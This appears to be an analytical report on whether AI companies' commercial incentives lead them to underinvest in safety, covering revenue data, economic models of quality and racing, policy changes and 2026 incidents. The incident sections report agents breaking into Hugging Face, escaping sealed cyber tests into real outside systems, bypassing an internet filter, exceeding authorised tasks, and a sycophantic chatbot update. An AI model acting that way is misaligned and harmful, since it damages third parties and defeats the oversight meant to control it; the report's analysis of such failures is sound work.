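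Most of OpenAI's recent growth seems to have come from work rather than casual use. Blake reports that coding agents helped push business customers' share of revenue past half in the third quarter. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破* (2026) reports that business revenue doubled from the previous quarter. If business revenue was exactly half of the total, it grew by $2.5 billion, while other revenue grew from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Businesses would then account for about three-quarters of the growth.

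Revenue doesn't show how much of this demand depends on better models, since businesses may also be finding more uses for existing abilities. OpenAI had also cut its prices, but price cuts alone probably don't explain the rise in revenue. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a company hosting an open model cuts its price by 10%, its usage rises by about 11%, and they expect a smaller response across the whole market. If so, a general price cut would leave total revenue flat or lower in the short run, although cheaper AI might attract many more customers over several years.

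EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in two months and results nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Revenue could have stalled because buyers are satisfied with the systems they have, but also because customers are leaving for Anthropic or paying lower prices. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In the same filing, Anthropic warns that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Companies routinely list such risks before they sell shares, so the warning isn't a forecast.

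### Whether investment would stop

A small group of demanding customers can support an AI company even if most users are satisfied. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 900 pay nothing, 90 pay $20 a month, and 10 are programmers who each spend $856 a month on a coding agent, the average per developer at the company that He and colleagues studied. The programmers are 1% of the users but supply 83% of the revenue. Even if models were good enough for the other 99%, the AI company would still earn most of its money from people who might want something better.

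Stock-market data suggest that investors make a similar distinction. *AI Premium*, a working paper based on 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, finds higher returns on shares more exposed to heavy, paid use of closed models, but no such premium for casual or open-weight use. However, higher returns can be compensation for risk, so they don't prove that demand for frontier models will last.

Investment could also stop while models are still far from good enough. On the investor podcast Excess Returns (*Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue*), Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Data centres last several years, so one year's sales needn't cover that year's construction, but investors are counting on much more demand than exists today. OpenAI's operating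 loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. If investors stopped covering such losses, development could slow even though customers still wanted better models.

Anthropic has made spending commitments that depend on demand continuing to grow. Its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and it expects to incur half of that by the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in October. The commitments show what a seller expects, but not how much of the computing will go into better models, because running existing models for more customers also takes a great deal of computing.

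Developers also use their own best models. METR judged that AI assistance had caused most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, so the company has a reason to improve its models even if outside buyers are content.

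## Why a company might stop paying for safety and quality

A company can have strong reasons to keep improving its models and still spend too little on making them safe. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous behaviour, training it to refuse harmful requests and delaying a release to fix faults. A company that cares only about profit stops adding this work when the next round would cost more than it brings back in sales and avoided lawsuits. It spends less than would be best for society because it ignores harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller, which economists call a negative externality.

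In this invented example, each round of safety work costs a company $10 million, including the cost of delay, and does half as much good as the one before.

| Round | Cost | Return to the company | Harm to outsiders avoided | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | $32m | $64m | $96m |
| 2 | $10m | $16m | $32m | $48m |
| 3 | $10m | $8m | $16m | $24m |
| 4 | $10m | $4m | $8m | $12m |
| 5 | $10m | $2m | $4m | $6m |

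The company stops after round 2 because round 3 would lose it $2 million. Four rounds would be best for society, and skipping the last two means losing a net benefit of $16 million. If courts made the company pay for half of the harm to outsiders, round 3 would be worth $16 million to it, and it would stop after round 3 instead.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen, which in 2018 recalled over 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. Drivers will pay for brakes that protect them, but the pedestrians a faulty car might hit have no say in the sale. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assume that companies care only about profit in order to analyse a kind of worst case, though they don't think this is true.

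### Buyers who don't affect the price

Companies may also neglect quality that their own customers want. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributes this to prices, which reflect what a product is worth to the marginal buyer, who would leave if it cost slightly more, but not how much the other buyers value quality.

Suppose a more careful model would cost a company $5 more per subscriber. It would be worth $10 more to the average subscriber, but only $2 more to those close to cancelling. The company could raise its price by only about $2 without losing anyone, so it may not offer the model, even though its customers as a group would gain.

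Ellison, in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, states the problem formally. Buyers' types, θ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and higher types value the product more. A monopolist that sells to a share *q* of them chooses *q* and the quality *s* to maximise

profit = q × [v(s; 1 − q) − c(s)]

where *v* is the product's value to the marginal buyer, whose type is 1 − q, and *c* is the cost per unit. The monopolist raises quality until a little more would cost as much as the marginal buyer would pay for it. A planner acting for society would use the average value among everyone served.

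This doesn't always make quality too low. Suppose a buyer values quality s at θ × s, where θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, and that quality costs s²/2 per unit. The monopolist serves a third of the buyers at a quality of 2/3, below the 5/6 that would be best for them. But the planner would serve two-thirds of all buyers, including some who care less about quality, and would therefore also choose 2/3.

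An AI company can instead have a reason to provide more safety than its average customer would pay for, if its marginal customers are hospitals and banks that worry about safety more than its existing customers do. Companies can also sell a careful version at a higher price, although that helps only with faults that buyers know about.

### Quality that buyers can't see

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, shows that trade can stop when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, used cars are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At a lower price, the owners of the better cars in this group won't sell either,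 and the average car is still worth only three-quarters of its price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The market for AI has not collapsed, because customers can judge much of what they buy. The argument applies to the part they can't judge, such as whether a model occasionally leaves a security hole in the code it writes. A company that spends $50 million removing such faults can't charge more for its model if customers can't tell it from a rival's. If customers judge all AI by the same general impression, most of the benefit of that spending goes to the company's competitors.

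Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who know their cars' faults, an AI developer may not know how risky its own model is, because neural networks are hard to interpret, as Askell and colleagues point out. A developer in that position has to pay to find faults as well as to fix them, and may sincerely underestimate the danger.

Akerlof discusses several remedies. A guarantee moves the risk of a fault to the seller, a brand name lets dissatisfied customers buy less from that seller in future, and licensing certifies a minimum standard. Brand names work only if customers eventually discover the fault. If customers can't trace a failure to the model, guarantees would also be hard to enforce, which leaves outside testing or licensing.

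### A race between rivals

Competition can make a company less careful than it would be alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

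A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all of them choose the same caution. A team that lowers its caution by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. In return, it accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

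s = µ/(e × n)

or full caution if that number is above 1. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous, while a larger µ makes it safer, because capability then matters more to the result than cutting corners. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to calculate the chance of disaster when µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's known |
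|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will take risks because it can't win otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader becomes less cautious when a rival is close behind. Either of these two cases can be the more dangerous one. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public.

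Benchmarks and leaderboards give real companies a fairly good idea of where their rivals stand, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. That isn't a good argument for secrecy, because companies that can't observe each other will struggle to agree on limits, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single finish line and a single decision about caution, whereas AI companies release systems repeatedly and can learn from small failures.

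### The case that the market rewards care

Much of what researchers call safety is also what customers pay for, such as a coding agent that follows instructions and doesn't invent test results. The standard example is InstructGPT, from 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on people's judgements of its answers, and the result was more useful because it did what users asked. Reliability can be worth a lot, as in the earlier example of a 50-step job, where the more accurate model left the buyer $39 better off.

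Companies also fear lawsuits, regulation and loss of reputation. According to Askell and colleagues, these pressures probably explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too profit from being first. Being first may also matter less in AI than it does in the racing model. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages are often greater than the leader's.

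Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. Halving the risk would save society an expected $5 billion but the developer only $250 million. Insurance has the same limit if the damage exceeds what insurers can cover.

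If companies would all prefer a careful industry but each fears losing ground by being careful alone, they have what Askell and colleagues call a collective action problem. They list five conditions that make cooperation easier:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A careful company loses little if its rivals cheat.
- A cheat gains little.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful.

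Companies and others can improve these conditions by sharing safety research, opening development to outside oversight, rewarding firms that meet safety standards and correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. Outside oversight seems particularly useful because a company risks less by being careful when it can verify its rivals' conduct. Companies could still compete on research and price.

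### Which failures the market will fix

These theories conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different failures.

| Kind of failure | Example | Will the market fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and frequent | Code that doesn't run | Mostly, because customers switch to a better model |
| Rare but severe | An agent deletes a customer's only copy of its records | Partly, through contracts, insurance and publicity |
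| Hidden from the buyer | Advice that flatters the user and is wrong | Rarely, unless outside testers expose it |
| Borne by third parties | Help with a fraud against someone else | Only if law or reputation makes the company pay |

Rare failures are hard to price because few customers ever see one. Suppose one model makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 jobs and another once in a million. A business that gives either model 1,000 jobs has at least a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, so it can't tell from its own experience which is safer. Across ten million jobs, the first model would cause about 100 disasters and the second about 10. The developer could see this difference if customers reported what went wrong.

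One failure can belong to several rows. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the failure is rare and extremely severe, the harm falls on third parties, and the user who caused it got what he wanted. Customer demand therefore gives a developer almost no reason to prevent it.

### Which kinds of safety improve with capability

A company doesn't have to pay separately for kinds of safety that improve whenever its models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to identify these kinds. It combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. In the table, a positive figure means more capable models tended to be safer.

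| Safety property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) | −31% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (avoiding sycophancy) | −67% |
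| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The last figure follows almost by definition, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. The other figures are more informative. More capable models knew more about ethics but didn't behave more ethically in the games. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low, and scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated strongly with capability.

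A company can therefore report a better "safety" score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. It makes Akerlof's problem worse for buyers, because a score that seems to reveal hidden quality may only measure capability. The choice of formula alone can mislead them. One common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy itself, compared with 20.1% for another measure that removes the effect of accuracy.

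The models in that study are now old, but newer work also finds that safety doesn't reliably follow capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge tended to be better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). These correlations come from only 20 and 21 models, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. They also found that a model that always answered "unsafe" on one benchmark would get a higher headline score than five of the 21 models they scored on it.

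*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to behave safely. In the human-rights scenarios of *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

Some evidence is more encouraging. On the Japanese medical questions in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), larger models were safer in all five model series tested. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that models become more aware of danger as they get larger, but further growth can make them too eager to help. Part of an apparent safety gain may also come from competence alone. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning for robots. As the models got larger, safety improved about half as fast as planning ability, and awareness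 of danger only a sixth as fast. Larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that whether a risk rises or falls as models grow depends on the risk and often on the method. Even within Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models, while sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

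Developers can probably change these trends if they pay to. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, scoring 1.94 to Flash's 1.71. In Gemini 3.0, both scores were lower, and Pro's (1.46) was slightly better than Flash's (1.53). Better training is a plausible cause, although outsiders can't confirm what Google changed.

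Some kinds of safety don't improve as models become more capable, and customers often don't reward them. Users may not notice sycophancy, or may enjoy it, and a successful jailbreak often harms someone other than the user. General competence does improve with capability, and customers would pay for it anyway.

### What a slowdown or an acceleration would change

Either a slowdown or an acceleration could make the company in the first table drop its second round of safety work. Suppose progress slows because customers think models are good enough and start to choose the cheapest. If this halves the company's return on safety work, the second round brings in only $8 million and the company stops after the first. The kinds of safety that improve with capability would also stop improving.

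Companies that can no longer compete on ability might compete on reliability instead, which would raise the return on spending on safety and quality. A slowdown would also give customers more time to learn which models fail, and courts and regulators more time to respond. It could still make racing worse if it let rivals catch up with the leader. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, catching up is like a smaller µ, so caution has more effect on who wins, though a smaller prize might offset this.

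Faster progress makes delay more expensive. If the best models gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a company that holds back a model for three months falls almost 4 points behind. At twice that pace, it falls 7.5 points behind. If the faster pace doubles the full cost of each round to $20 million, the company again stops after one. But most of the extra cost is business that a rival gains, which isn't a loss to society, so about four rounds would still be best for society.

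Askell and colleagues argue that market forces and liability may do little to encourage safety if progress is sudden or very rapid. A company might gain so much from a large lead that customers' reactions hardly matter, and the law may not keep up. Cooperation also becomes harder because companies have fewer chances to reward or punish each other's behaviour.

A company that pulls far ahead has more room to be careful, and AI could also speed up safety research. If the pace of progress doubled but AI halved the length of a three-month test, a company would lose no more ground during the test than it does now. But some faults appear only after months of use by many customers, and faster research can't shorten that wait much. Acceleration therefore seems a greater threat than a slowdown to safety work on rare, hidden and third-party harms. A slowdown would at least leave more time to make companies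 pay for those harms.

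## What AI companies have done about safety and quality since 2025

Weak customer demand and racing against competitors can both lead an AI company to do too little safety work, but public failures can push it to do more. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have provided several examples of racing and of reacting to failures. It is harder to find a clear case of a company stopping safety work because its customers thought its models were safe enough.

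### Shorter tests and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. Shorter testing isn't always weaker, because a company can automate checks that people used to run by hand. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety efforts, that outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research received early versions of the o3 model as well as the final candidates for release, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Early access gives testers more time, but further training can change a model's behaviour, so they also need enough time with the final version.

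An update to GPT-4o that same month was a clearer failure. The new version affirmed almost anything users told it, and OpenAI soon withdrew it. Days earlier, an OpenAI employee had boasted that the company had never shipped an update to that model so quickly. A company competing on speed could easily neglect a fault like sycophancy.

### The safety level Anthropic didn't define

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests it would use to detect when a model was close to ASL-4.

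In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. By then it had described in general terms which capabilities would require ASL-4, but Obsolete found that it had not published the detailed warning tests.

Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March, less than two months before the release. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to review its whole list of dangerous capabilities whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This view of how capabilities develop is reasonable, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it shortly before it comes due. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Anthropic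 can't simply change the policy at any time, because its board has to approve revisions.

The release of Opus 4 is also evidence of continued investment. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, though it hadn't established that the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had done this at "reasonable costs". In the same spring as the release, the company also gave up a promise about work it hadn't finished.

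### Dropping the promise to pause

The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise.

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND says security that could stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

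The company had also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models were available before such studies could finish.

Anthropic now promises to delay only in some situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
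|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
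| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least caution. Anthropic said that it hadn't yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before keeping it had seriously hurt the company.

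The commentator Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the new policy stops a release. He says Anthropic has to make a strong argument that a model is safe, but it also decides which arguments are strong. He thinks fixed levels were meant to make the company follow its rules when they became burdensome or admit that it hadn't.

Anthropic replies, in effect, that it could have kept the old form of the policy by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to make compliance easy. Stating honestly what it won't do alone is better than that. But Mowshowitz seems right about the incentives, because a company most needs a binding rule when it would profit from breaking it.

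Anthropic promises much less than it recommends for the industry. For AI that dramatically speeds up research, it says every developer should show that even a malicious employee with full access couldn't use the system to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but no guarantee that these will be enough.

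Version 3.0 does commit Anthropic to more disclosure. The company has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outsiders review it. METR could find that the August report understated Anthropic's acceleration partly because Anthropic had published the report and shown METR the private version.

That finding may soon test the conditional promises. Version 3.0 is meant to count a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is close to that, although METR used a later baseline. Even so, Anthropic would have to delay under the first row only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was just behind Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so Anthropic could probably continue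 without breaking that promise. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, the analysis he promised in November should also explain where the company stands against its policy. The terms may have changed since version 3.0, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

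The next pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

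OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October was more precautionary. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authorised tasks. OpenAI found this fault in testing, before customers could, although that summer's incidents had given the company good reason to look for it.

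Anthropic had similar trouble. Its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In August, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Customers pay for reliability and privacy, so that move could make commercial sense even without concern for outsiders.

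None of these decisions had an obvious effect on sales at the time. Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter. But a company can keep selling its existing models while training is paused, so any effect on sales would come later, if the next model is late or worse than it would have been. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a two-week delay sets a company back about 0.6 points, which few customers would notice.

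Shelving a release could cost more, and OpenAI may have lost some sales by doing so. Its annualised revenue stalled in the autumn, roughly when one would expect to see the effect, though there are other plausible explanations. OpenAI didn't have to give up a generation of models, because it had a newer one within about two months. Outside testers were scoring GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

### Letting evaluators in

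In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could expose faults that buyers can't see.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have offices and company computers, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though one Reuters source said Anthropic became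 more open as the talks went on.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and Tom's Guide points out that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

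On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

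Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo talks to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. But the terms do prevent OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and they allow Apollo to explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

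Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, that would weaken the assessments, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

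### Measuring effort

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is neglecting safety, because the public figures on how much money, staff and computing power it devotes to safety are poor. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. For Anthropic, that averages $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. But this is only an intention and covers one kind of safety work, so it doesn't show how much the company spends on safety overall.

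Headcounts are also a poor measure of safety work. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from a documentary that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 on AI safety. The ratio depends almost entirely on who is counted as a safety worker. An engineer who makes a coding agent follow instructions more reliably may be doing safety work, product work or both. Counting published safety papers would miss any work that companies keep secret.

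The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index takes a broader approach. A panel of independent experts grades companies, based partly on a survey that the companies fill in themselves. The *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, and 16 of them concern policies for whistleblowers. The answers are useful for identifying companies that have no policy, but they can't show whether employees trust a policy that exists. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals suggests that this trust matters at least as much as having a policy.

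### Pressure from outside

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. It still seems to have some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its new assessments support its commitments under the accord.

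Legal pressure is growing too. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Illinois law requires audits. A legal duty has an advantage over a company's promise because it also binds careless rivals, which removes much of Anthropic's stated reason for not acting alone.

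The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Moran gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, 3% of which is about $1 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Revenue isn't profit, but a $1 billion fine might not deter a company that expected to lose much of such growth if it delayed.

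Laws meant to enforce companies' safety promises can also discourage companies from making them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic now calls its plans "goals" rather than commitments so that it won't risk violating those laws. There is no direct evidence of that motive, but a company would have less reason to avoid making promises if the law set minimum safety standards instead of only holding the company to its own promises.

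Employees have pushed for more caution through resignations and an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but shareholders may push for less. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, promises to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe, whatever the business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

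Investors paid $83 a share, above the range Anthropic had proposed, two months after Amodei called for slower progress. They may have thought a slowdown would cost the company little, or that it wouldn't happen. METR's assessment can't settle this, because it ended less than seven weeks after his call and most of the acceleration it measured came before the call.

### Which explanation fits best

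The record fits "reacting to incidents" best, at least for 2026. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins and escapes by its own agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to embedded evaluators only after those incidents became public. Racing better explains why Anthropic changed its promises, and the company says so fairly openly. Both explanations can be true, because a company in a race may go as fast as it can until something goes wrong, then slow down for a few weeks.

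The claim that companies are stopping at "good enough" has the least support. Neither company said that its customers were satisfied with existing safeguards, and both took on more safety work in 2026. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are the best evidence that companies sometimes act before an incident.

Cases like these are a biased sample because companies announce their pauses, but the tests they didn't run usually become known only if a fault those tests would have found causes trouble. We also don't know what OpenAI would have done without the break-in at Hugging Face, or how much harm its pauses prevented. Without an estimate of that harm, we couldn't tell from even a complete list of a company's safety work whether it was doing enough.

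Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a profitable model for many months over a fault no outsider knew about, while a close rival released its own. GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest example so far, but OpenAI shelved it under intense public scrutiny and had a successor within about two months.
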